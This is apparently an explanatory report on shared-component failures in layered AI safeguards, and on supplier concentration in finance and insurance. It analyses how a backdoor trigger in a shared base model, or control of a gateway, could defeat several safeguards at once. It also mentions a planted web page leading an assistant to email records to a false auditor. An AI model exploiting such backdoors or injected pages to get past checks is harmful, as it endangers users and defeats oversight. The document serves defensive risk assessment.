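An analyst can instead make a conditional estimate by assuming the attack occurs and calculating what follows. Suppose A contains a backdoor that always works in its descendants, and that the attacker knows the trigger. The action checker doesn't descend from A, so it still misses 2% of harmful requests.

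| Given attack | As built | Action checker off the gateway | Classifier on another base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request contains A's trigger | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0009 |
| The attacker controls the gateway | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |

Giving the classifier a new base model barely reduces the accidental total, but it cuts the chance that a triggered request succeeds by a factor of more than 20. Without the conditional estimate, the company might reject that change as a waste of money. Triggered requests would cause as many failures as everything else combined if they made up about 2.6% of harmful requests (0.00053 ÷ 0.0205). Managers can discuss whether that share is plausible without knowing the true one.

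There is also a good case for leaving the number out. The action checker's average of 0.02 is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who keeps trying, since 50 independent attempts at that rate have about a 64% chance of at least one success. Once a conditional figure is in the report, someone will probably multiply it by a guessed frequency and add the product to the accidental total, where it will look as well founded as the gateway's 0.0005. If the guess is small enough, the attack may drop off the list of things to fix. Leaving the event without a number prevents this, and the tree can still show that control of the gateway alone defeats all three safeguards, while A's trigger defeats two.

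On balance, a conditional estimate is worth reporting when tests support it, for example when the company has run a known trigger through all three finished safeguards. The estimate should appear in its own table and not be added to the total for accidental failures. A backdoor with an unknown trigger should stay in the tree as an event without a probability, with a note listing the safeguards it could defeat.

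## Choosing what to separate and what to keep common

The fault tree shows which shared parts contribute most to the company's risk, but it may not be worth separating all of them. Each separation costs money, adds something new that can fail, and usually removes only some of the shared causes. The best evidence on how much a second, different component helps comes from N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and the system takes the majority answer.

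### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson tested the method in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results for a test case differed from those of a trusted reference program.

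Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07% of cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). They actually did so 1,255 times, and on two cases eight programs failed together. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved students from both universities. For example, several programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of the two angles. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

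*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that voting still reduced the average failure rate from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for groups of three, an improvement by a factor of about 18. Based on the published failure counts, the rate for groups of three would have been about 0.000001 if the programs had failed independently, an improvement by a factor of more than 600.

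Knight and Leveson were replying to Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students. These critics argued that the student programmers in the experiment had followed a casual process, that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults, and that their own experiments had given different results. Knight and Leveson answered that they could find no evidence that those experiments had tested for independence. They also pointed to a NASA-led study, in which one of the critics had taken part. It used a development method close to the critics' own and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to reduce the faults behind correlated failures.

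Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about independence. But they claimed only that independence failed for this one problem, and they said explicitly that N-version programming might still be useful.

### Recent tests with AI models

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the initial 200 test cases, and 27 of those passed all of the next million. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the task asked for the smallest circle that contains them. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same cases.

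Groups of three programs failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs. One program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the single-program average. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so much of the benefit of grouping came from outvoting that one program.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered more tasks, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if their failures were independent, or 27% if one model had written all three. Yet single-model groups were slightly more reliable, passing every test for a problem 92% of the time, compared with 90% for mixed groups. One possible reason is that the strongest models had more programs that passed the initial screening,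 so they may have supplied more of the single-model groups.

Both studies tested programs written by models, not models that judge messages, so their figures don't apply to the company's safeguards. They do show that using models from different suppliers can help even when it doesn't make failures independent.

### How varying difficulty makes failures coincide

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained why separately written programs fail together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe the explanation in terms of a difficulty function, θ(x). This is the probability that a program picked at random from all those a development process could produce will fail on input x. Two programs from separate teams fail independently on any one input, so both fail on it with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

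P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the probability that two programs fail together is higher than the product of their individual failure probabilities, even if the teams never influence each other.

Suppose the company has two safeguards from separate teams that used similar methods, and that 5% of harmful requests are hard to recognise:

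| Requests | Share | Each safeguard misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 5% | 21% | 4.41% |
| All | 100% | 2% | 0.23% |

The joint miss rate is the square of the average (0.04%) plus the variance (0.19%), which comes to 0.23%. This is almost six times the 0.04% that multiplication gives.

Difficulty can also come from operating conditions. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of two similar pumps in an emergency cooling system. If one fails, the conditions are probably stressful for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. A burst of traffic could also stress two filters that run on similar servers.

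Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs from deliberately different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the variance gives way to a covariance:

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance between two safeguards' miss rates can be negative. Suppose the second safeguard also misses 2% of requests overall but has trouble with a different 5%. In each of the two hard groups, one safeguard misses 21% of requests and the other misses 1%, so 0.21% get past both. In the remaining 90% of requests, 0.01% get past both. Overall, 0.03% of requests get past both safeguards, compared with 0.04% if the safeguards were independent.

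Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, so an assessor has to measure it. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. The benefit of different methods also depends on how the system combines its components. Equally good but different methods help on average if each safeguard can block a request alone, as in the company's system, but they can make the result worse in a two-out-of-three vote.

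### Training several models on the same data

If the company trains its own safeguards, it could train them on different data, or on the same data with different random seeds. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, prove results about when each approach can reduce joint failures. They study how often several classifiers trained on one sample all get the same input wrong.

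Some joint failures come from gaps in the sample. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests uses a code word that no model can recognise without having seen an example. A random sample of 1,000 requests contains no example about 37% of the time. Every classifier trained on that sample may then miss the code word, however many the company trains. To cut the chance of such a gap to 0.1%, the company would need about 6,900 requests. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing the chance of joint failure on such an input to γ requires an amount of data that grows in proportion to log(1/γ).

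Other failures come from random choices during training, and retraining with new seeds can reduce these if the learning method is stable. Here "stable" means that with the same seed, two different samples lead to the same verdict on a given input with probability at least 1 − ρ. If a single trained model gets that input wrong with probability q, where q is below one half, then for at least 1 − √ρ of samples,

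P(all k models are wrong) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

With q = 0.05, ρ = 0.0001 and three models, the bound is 0.11³, or about 0.0013, and it holds for at least 99% of samples. Three models trained on separate samples would do better, at 0.05³, or 0.000125. Stability also takes a lot of data, because the amount required grows roughly as 1/ρ² or faster. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider separate samples more practical unless the developer needs stability for another reason.

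The proofs cover classifiers with two possible answers and assume that training examples and future requests come from the same source. An attacker who invents a new kind of request breaks that assumption. Cohen and colleagues also leave models that share pretrained components to future work, so the proofs don't show how much the company would gain by fine-tuning two descendants of A on different examples. Even with fully separate data, some inputs remain harder than others, so Eckhardt and Lee's variance would still raise the average rate of joint failure.

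### What each change removes, leaves and costs

Jones recommends reducing common-cause failures with different technologies and manufacturers, physical separation, and no shared control, power or location. The company has several ways to apply this advice:

| Change | Shared cause it removes | What it leaves | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model family for one safeguard | Faults inherited from A's weights, and usually its tokenizer | Common web data, hard requests, the engine and gateway | Training, testing and running a second model |
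| A safeguard that isn't a language model | Faults in weights, tokenizers and training data | Mistakes in its rules or lists | Narrow coverage, upkeep, blocked legitimate actions |
| Separate update dates | A bad new release that reaches every safeguard at once | Bugs that are already in every version | Later fixes, several versions to support |
| Pinned and mirrored packages | Unreviewed changes and outages at the public package site | Faults in the approved version | Staff time to review and update packages |
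| A second search provider | Errors, gaps and outages in one index | False pages that both indexes contain | Fees, conflicting results, another company that sees the queries |
| Separate keys | One stolen key that controls every safeguard | An administrator account that can read all the keys | More keys to store and renew |

**Another model family.** In the fault-tree example, moving the classifier to another base model barely changed the accidental risk but greatly reduced the risk from a backdoor in A. The company should choose the new model by testing candidates on harmful exchanges that the filter misses, not by average accuracy, since more accurate models tend to have more errors in common. If the company then keeps retraining both safeguards until they pass one common set of tests, they may end up with the same remaining gaps. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant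 Software* examines a similar trade-off in software, where testing makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse.

One safeguard that isn't a language model is a rule that the email tool could apply, refusing to send records to any address that isn't on a list taken from signed contracts. This would stop the email to the false auditor, however persuasive the planted page was, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from sending the wrong records to a genuine supplier. The rule should run inside the email tool rather than in the gateway, where a fault could bypass it. Aircraft designers similarly fit instruments that measure speed or altitude by different physical principles. Littlewood and colleagues caution that even this doesn't guarantee independent design faults, since the people who process the two signals may find the same situations difficult.

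**Separate update dates.** The company might update the filter on Monday, the classifier on Thursday and the action checker the following Monday. If someone discovers a bad release within three days, it would reach only one safeguard. But a security fix on the same schedule would leave the action checker exposed for an extra week. Urgent fixes should therefore go to all three at once, after a short test.

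**Pinned and mirrored packages.** A mirror is a private copy of the packages that the company has approved. Users who had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM avoided both malicious releases in 2026, and a mirror also lets the company rebuild its servers when the public site is down. However, all three safeguards then depend on the mirror, and anyone who can alter it can affect all of them. Few people should have that access, and the company should store the packages' hashes outside the mirror.

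A second search provider is most useful for questions with no authoritative record, because when a record exists, looking it up is usually cheaper. The company also has to decide what the checker should do when the two providers disagree. Blocking every such case will stop some legitimate actions, but if the checker accepts either source, one false page is enough to get a wrong action approved.

Giving each safeguard its own key is probably the easiest change. Each key should allow only what its safeguard needs, and none should give access to the others. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker started with one credential and collected several people's, so having many keys isn't enough. The expiry dates should also differ, because all three safeguards can stop at once if their keys expire on the same day.

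### The case for keeping a part common

One carefully maintained component can be safer than several neglected ones. Suppose all three safeguards share an engine that the company knows well and that fails open 0.0001 of the time. The company could replace it with three less familiar engines that each fail open 0.01 of the time. If the new engines failed independently, all three would fail open together only 0.000001 of the time. But if 2% of each engine's failures involved all three, perhaps because the same staff configured them or their developers had copied the same code, the joint rate would be at least 0.0002, twice that of the single engine. In this example, separate engines are safer only if less than about 1% of each engine's failures involve all three.

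Separation can also increase the risk of events that need only one failure. A malicious package on any one server might steal customer records. If each of three packages has a 1% chance of compromise in a year, using all three raises the chance of at least one compromise from 1% to about 3%. The company would be less likely to lose all its safeguards at once but more likely to have a malicious package on one of its servers. Which risk matters more depends on the top event.

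A common component also needs only one fix. With three engines, the company has to follow three sets of security notices, find out whether each engine has the flaw, and test three updates. A small team may do this late or not at all. Someone who works with one engine every day is also more likely to notice when it behaves oddly.

Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. Separate software teams would have had to limit their communication with the system engineers, and Boeing regarded that communication as an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Both companies did use more than one type of processor. An AI developer faces a similar choice if keeping two safeguard teams apart means neither hears about the attacks the other has seen.

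The money for a second version of a program could instead be spent on improving the first. Littlewood and colleagues cite an experiment in which a second program masked about 70% of the first one's failures, which looks like modestly good value if two versions cost twice as much as one. Nobody can say in general whether improving the first version would have achieved more for the same money. Improvement gets harder as a program gets better, which favours a second version when the first is already very good. If the first still has obvious faults, fixing those is likely to be the better use of the money.

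### When a weaker but different safeguard is worth having

Littlewood and colleagues point out that a very different method can still be a bad choice if it produces much less reliable programs. Two programs from the better method may fail together less often than one program from each method. The company faces this choice if it wants to replace its output classifier with a weaker one from another model family.

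Leave the action checker aside, and let f be the filter's miss rate, c the classifier's miss rate, and R their joint-failure ratio, which is 1 for independent safeguards. Both miss a harmful exchange with probability f × c × R. A replacement with miss rate d and ratio R′ lowers this probability only if

d < c × R ÷ R′.

Suppose the filter and the current classifier each miss 2% of harmful exchanges and have a ratio of 4, while the filter and the replacement have a ratio of 1.5. The replacement's break-even miss rate is 2% × 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 5.3%. It can therefore miss more than twice as many harmful exchanges as the current classifier and still reduce joint misses.

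This calculation assumes that the filter has a chance to catch every harmful exchange. Sometimes the user's message is harmless and only the assistant's reply is harmful, so the classifier is the only one of the two that can catch it. If such cases make up 5% of harmful exchanges, the total miss rate is

0.95 × f × c × R + 0.05 × c.

| Classifier | Miss rate | Ratio | Both miss, if the filter can help | Total miss rate |
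|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 2% | 4 | 0.16% | 0.25% |
| Different, slightly weaker | 3% | 1.5 | 0.09% | 0.24% |
| Different, weaker | 4% | 1.5 | 0.12% | 0.31% |
| Different, much weaker | 8% | 1.5 | 0.24% | 0.63% |

The break-even miss rate falls to about 3.2%. A replacement with a 4% miss rate would reduce joint misses by a quarter but raise total risk by a quarter.

The company needs enough data to tell the candidates apart. Suppose it runs both classifiers on 100 harmful exchanges that the filter missed, and the current one misses 8 while the replacement misses 5. The difference could easily be due to chance. If they missed 80 and 50 out of 1,000, the evidence that the replacement is better would be fairly strong. The company also needs a separate test on exchanges with harmless messages and harmful replies, because testing on the filter's misses doesn't measure how well the classifiers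 catch those.

If the company can afford to run both classifiers, it could keep the current one and add the weaker one. Adding a safeguard that can only block replies doesn't let more harm through, provided the company doesn't relax its other safeguards as a result. It does cause more false alarms. If each classifier wrongly blocks 1 in 100 harmless replies, the two together will block up to 2 in 100.

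## Watching shared components across many organisations

A company can estimate how often its own safeguards will fail together, but not how many other organisations will fail on the same day. Suppose 500 banks each have a 1% chance a year of losing their fraud filter for a day. If the filters fail for unrelated reasons, about five banks lose theirs in a typical year, on different days. If all 500 use the same filter and a single fault stops it everywhere, no bank loses its filter in most years, but about once a century they all lose it at once. In both cases, each bank would be correct to assess its own risk as 1% a year.

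Only someone who can compare the banks' records can tell these situations apart.

| Record | What it should contain | Closest equivalent in 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of dependencies | Every user's exact models and base models | EU financial firms' registers of technology contracts | Models that firms download without a contract |
| Incident reports | The component and version that failed | EU reports of major technology incidents | The public sees only anonymous totals |
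| Notices from supplier to user | Affected versions, the fault and what to do | Contract clauses and software advisories | Users of derivative models may never receive them |

### The EU's register of technology suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Each firm keeps a register of its contracts for technology services. In the European Commission's templates, firms also list the subcontractors behind critical functions and judge how hard each service would be to replace.

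The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, collected these registers and used them to choose which suppliers need direct oversight. According to Mondo Visione's *The European Supervisory Authorities Designate Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2025), the authorities considered each supplier's systemic importance, its role in critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. In November 2025 they named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. About 30 supervisors carry out the oversight, which includes annual risk analyses and on-site inspections, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

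None of the 19 is purely an AI company. In December 2026 Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable (CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*). Cloudflare isn't on the list, although a fault at the company cut off many users of ChatGPT and Claude on the day the authorities published the list. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) suggests that supervisors may reach such background suppliers by examining the subcontracting of designated companies.

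A more basic limit is that the register is based on contracts. If a bank downloads base model A and fine-tunes its own filter, it may have no contract with A's developer and so nothing to enter. If two other banks buy filters from different vendors, their registers will show two vendors, even if both filters are built on A. An extra field for the base model and its hash would let supervisors find many of these cases, if vendors know which base model their filter uses and disclose it.

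### What financial authorities know about AI suppliers

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed its members for *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). It received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collect data on AI use, usually by surveying financial firms. Only a few assess how critical the AI services are, and the FSB found little evidence that anyone examines in depth how easily firms could replace those services.

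Some of the best public figures come from a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Outside suppliers had implemented 33% of AI uses in UK finance, up from 17% in 2022. The three most frequently named model providers accounted for 44% of mentions, up from 18%, but a provider behind a small experiment may count as much as one behind a bank's fraud checks. Firms rated only about 16% of third-party uses as highly material. These figures support closer monitoring, but they can't be used to calculate a beta factor.

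The FSB recommends that authorities combine data across firms, and it proposes indicators such as the number of critical services that depend on one supplier and the time needed to switch. It also notes that open-weight models can reduce dependence on particular providers, because a firm can store them on its own machines. This reduces firms' exposure to a provider's outages, but if 500 banks move from a shared hosted service to the same open model, any fault in the model's weights reaches all of them.

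In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published draft guidance for the firms themselves. It describes firms that record their exposure to AI suppliers and the suppliers' own supply chains, plan how to leave a supplier, and keep a manual alternative where possible. It also describes banks that require suppliers to notify them of changes. The final guidance followed in October, with stronger recommendations on human oversight of AI agents, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. Neither version is binding. In August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, had also asked firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption that hits several firms or a shared technology at once, as Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*.

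### Incident reports

DORA also requires financial firms to report major technology incidents. They reported 3,383 in 2025, or about one for every five or six firms, according to National Law Review's *ESAs Publish First Report on Major ICT-Related Incidents Under DORA* (2026). About a third had cross-border effects. The main causes were system failures and events that began outside the firm, for example at a technology supplier.

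If one cloud outage affects 40 banks and all 40 report it, the total number of reports rises by 40 even though there was only one cause. Supervisors can group such reports if firms describe the cause well enough, but the law requires the published overview to be anonymous and aggregated. An outside assessor therefore can't use it to find out which component failed or how many firms it affected.

One reason for this secrecy is that a public list of which bank runs which faulty component would help attackers. But supervisors could publish the component's name and version, and roughly how many firms are affected, without naming the firms.

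### What model providers must tell those who build on them

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build those models into their own systems, and to keep it up to date. The documentation covers the model's capabilities and limits, its architecture, the software it works with, and the type and origin of its training data. Providers that have signed the voluntary code of practice also promise to answer these companies' requests for more information, normally within 14 days.

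The Act exempts most openly licensed models from this duty unless they pose what it calls systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The rules for general-purpose models do not separately require providers to warn every builder when someone finds a fault, and the closest requirement is the duty to update the documentation.

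Contracts fill part of the gap. DORA requires financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers to cover incident notification, audits and subcontracting, as Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026) explains. But these terms bind only suppliers who sign them, so they don't cover a hobbyist who uploads a free model.

The output classifier in the example shows how a warning could get lost. If A's developer found a fault, the news would have to pass through the developer of the instruction-following model, the hobbyist who compressed it, and the vendor before reaching the company. If each of the four handoffs happened promptly 80% of the time, the company would hear promptly only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The company should follow announcements about A directly rather than wait for a notice.

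### Security advisories for weights and datasets

A security advisory for software lists the affected package and versions, so a scanner can check them against a list of installed packages. This works for the programs around a model. In April 2025, for example, PyTorch's developers published an advisory for a flaw that let a malicious weight file run code, even in a loading mode meant to be safe. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32434 in CVE, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and installing a newer version fixes it.

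A backdoor that a model learned in training is harder to describe in this way. An advisory could give the faulty model's name and hash, but a scanner that looked for them would miss every fine-tuned or compressed copy. The advisory would also need to name the model's known derivatives, or at least give a test that users could run on their own models. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue that the FSB's draft recommends, describes techniques for attacking AI systems. It is useful for planning tests, but it doesn't list faulty models that a company can check against its inventory.

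The same problem arises earlier in development, with datasets. In December 2023 the maintainers of LAION-5B, a list of links to images, withdrew it after Stanford researchers found that it included links to child sexual abuse material. They released a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed. Developers could use it to clean their own copies of the list, but doing so did not change the models they had already trained.

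### One fault, many insurance claims

Insurers use the term "accumulation" for the risk that one event will produce many claims. Suppose one insurer covers all 500 banks and pays $1 million for each lost filter. It expects to pay $5 million a year on average, whether or not the failures are related. If they are unrelated, it will receive 12 claims or fewer in about 998 years out of 1,000, so $12 million will nearly always cover a year's claims. If all the failures have one cause, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $500 million.

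Even if a shared fault causes only a tenth of each bank's failures, the insurer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of owing at least $500 million. EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital for a 1-in-200-year loss, so an insurer could meet that standard and still be unable to pay.

Some insurers have responded with exclusions. Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion in 2025 for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could bear a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses caused by one AI provider's mistake. This is one broker's judgement rather than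 a modelled scenario.

Modelled figures are easier to find for cloud outages. After the fault in one Amazon region in October 2025, CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million. The top of that range is about 15 times the bottom, even though the estimate was made after the outage. Many policies pay only after a service has been down for several hours, so insured losses can be much smaller than total losses. Losses would be even harder to estimate for a fault that made many filters approve fraud while running normally.

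Exclusions leave the loss with the operator instead of the insurer. The operator should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers losses from a safeguard that gives wrong verdicts without any outage or break-in.

### What to do when a component proves faulty

Suppose that researchers publish the trigger for a backdoor in base model A. The company could proceed like this:

1. **Pin down the fault.** The company records the affected versions and hashes, the trigger, what the backdoor does, and who has confirmed it. Early accounts can be wrong, so each entry needs a date and a source.
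2. **Find the affected systems.** It searches the inventory for A and everything that descends from A, including fallback models and models that only labelled training data. An "unknown" still counts as a "yes", so the hosted assistant is on the list.
3. **Decide which safeguards it can still trust.** The input filter and the output classifier both descend from A, so neither can vouch for the other. The action checker doesn't, but the company should try the trigger on it before relying on it.
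4. **Isolate.** A person approves every email and edit until the company knows more. A simple text rule can block messages that contain the published trigger, though not variants of it. The company keeps the logs and a copy of the faulty model, because it will need both.
5. **Replace.** If the company rebuilt the filter and the classifier from B, all three safeguards would share B's weights. At least one of them should come from a third family. Other organisations will be looking for replacements in the same week, so a popular hosted service may run short of capacity.
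6. **Recheck derivatives and past decisions.** The company runs the trigger through every model that descends from A, and checks for any odd response as well as the published one, since fine-tuning can change what a backdoor does. It then searches its logs for the trigger, back to the day it installed the first affected model.
7. **Tell others.** It informs its vendor, its customers and, where the law requires it, its supervisor. It also blocks the old hashes, so that nobody restores the faulty model from a backup.

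The details depend on the component. If the embedding model were faulty, for instance, the company would also have to rebuild its document index, because the new model's embeddings wouldn't be comparable with the old model's.

### Why an open model is hard to recall

After PyPI removed the malicious LiteLLM releases, people could no longer download them from there. Copies already installed remained, but users could identify them by version number and install a clean release.

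Removing a model's page stops new downloads from that page, but copies may exist under other names on the same site, and anyone can upload another. In August 2024 Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image model, and other users kept a copy available on Hugging Face. Deleting the page can also make a fault harder to trace, because the model card and the original hashes may be lost too. Leaving the page up with a warning and blocking the download is usually better.

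Repairing a base model doesn't repair the models already fine-tuned from it. Each developer has to fine-tune again from the repaired weights, and some will have lost interest or no longer have the training data. Developers who used LoRA may be able to add their existing adapter to the repaired weights, but they would have to test the result as a new model.

Users also need the trigger to test their models, but publishing it gives it to attackers too. Software developers often tell major users about a flaw privately and publish the details after a fix is ready. The developer of an open model can warn the large hosting companies privately, but has no list of everyone else who built on the model.

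The provider of a hosted model, by contrast, can withdraw it from every customer within minutes, which stops the fault but may also cause an outage for all of them.

### Disclosure or limits on concentration

The argument for limits is that each of the 500 banks chooses the filter that suits it best and bears its own losses, but not the extra harm to the public when all the banks fail together. Even if a bank learns from a register that most of its rivals use the same model, it has little reason to switch to a worse one alone. Disclosure might therefore inform the banks without reducing their reliance on the same model. The FSB also describes suppliers that bundle chips, cloud services and models, which makes it more expensive for a customer to leave.

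Limits are difficult to design, however. A cap on each supplier's market share would miss two vendors that both build on A. A cap on each base model would require records of lineage that regulators don't have. Market shares also change quickly, as Qwen's did, so a regulator might force firms off a model they were already leaving. Some firms would end up with weaker models. The FSB says that well-resourced suppliers can improve resilience, and that too many suppliers can make a firm's systems hard to manage. In GFMA (2026), the Global Financial Markets Association, whose members would pay for stricter rules, asked the FSB to keep its guidance proportionate and based on principles rather than turn it into fixed rules.

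DORA allows firms to rely on the same few suppliers but has regulators inspect them. Inspectors can find poor control of releases or access tokens, but they are unlikely to find an unknown backdoor in a model. Other rules could make joint failures more likely. Denis Beau of the Bank of France has suggested that regulators could eventually set deadlines for installing security fixes, CNA reports. Deadlines would give attackers less time to use a known flaw, but every bank would then install the same release, with any fault in it, within the same few days.

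Disclosure has to come first, because nobody can set a sensible limit on the use of a shared component if that use isn't recorded. The case for going beyond disclosure is strongest where good alternatives exist and a joint failure would hurt many people outside the firms. Even there, requiring a fallback may be better than capping market share. For example, a regulator could require banks to have a fallback for payment checks that isn't derived from the main model, and test that it can handle the load if every bank switches to it on the same day.
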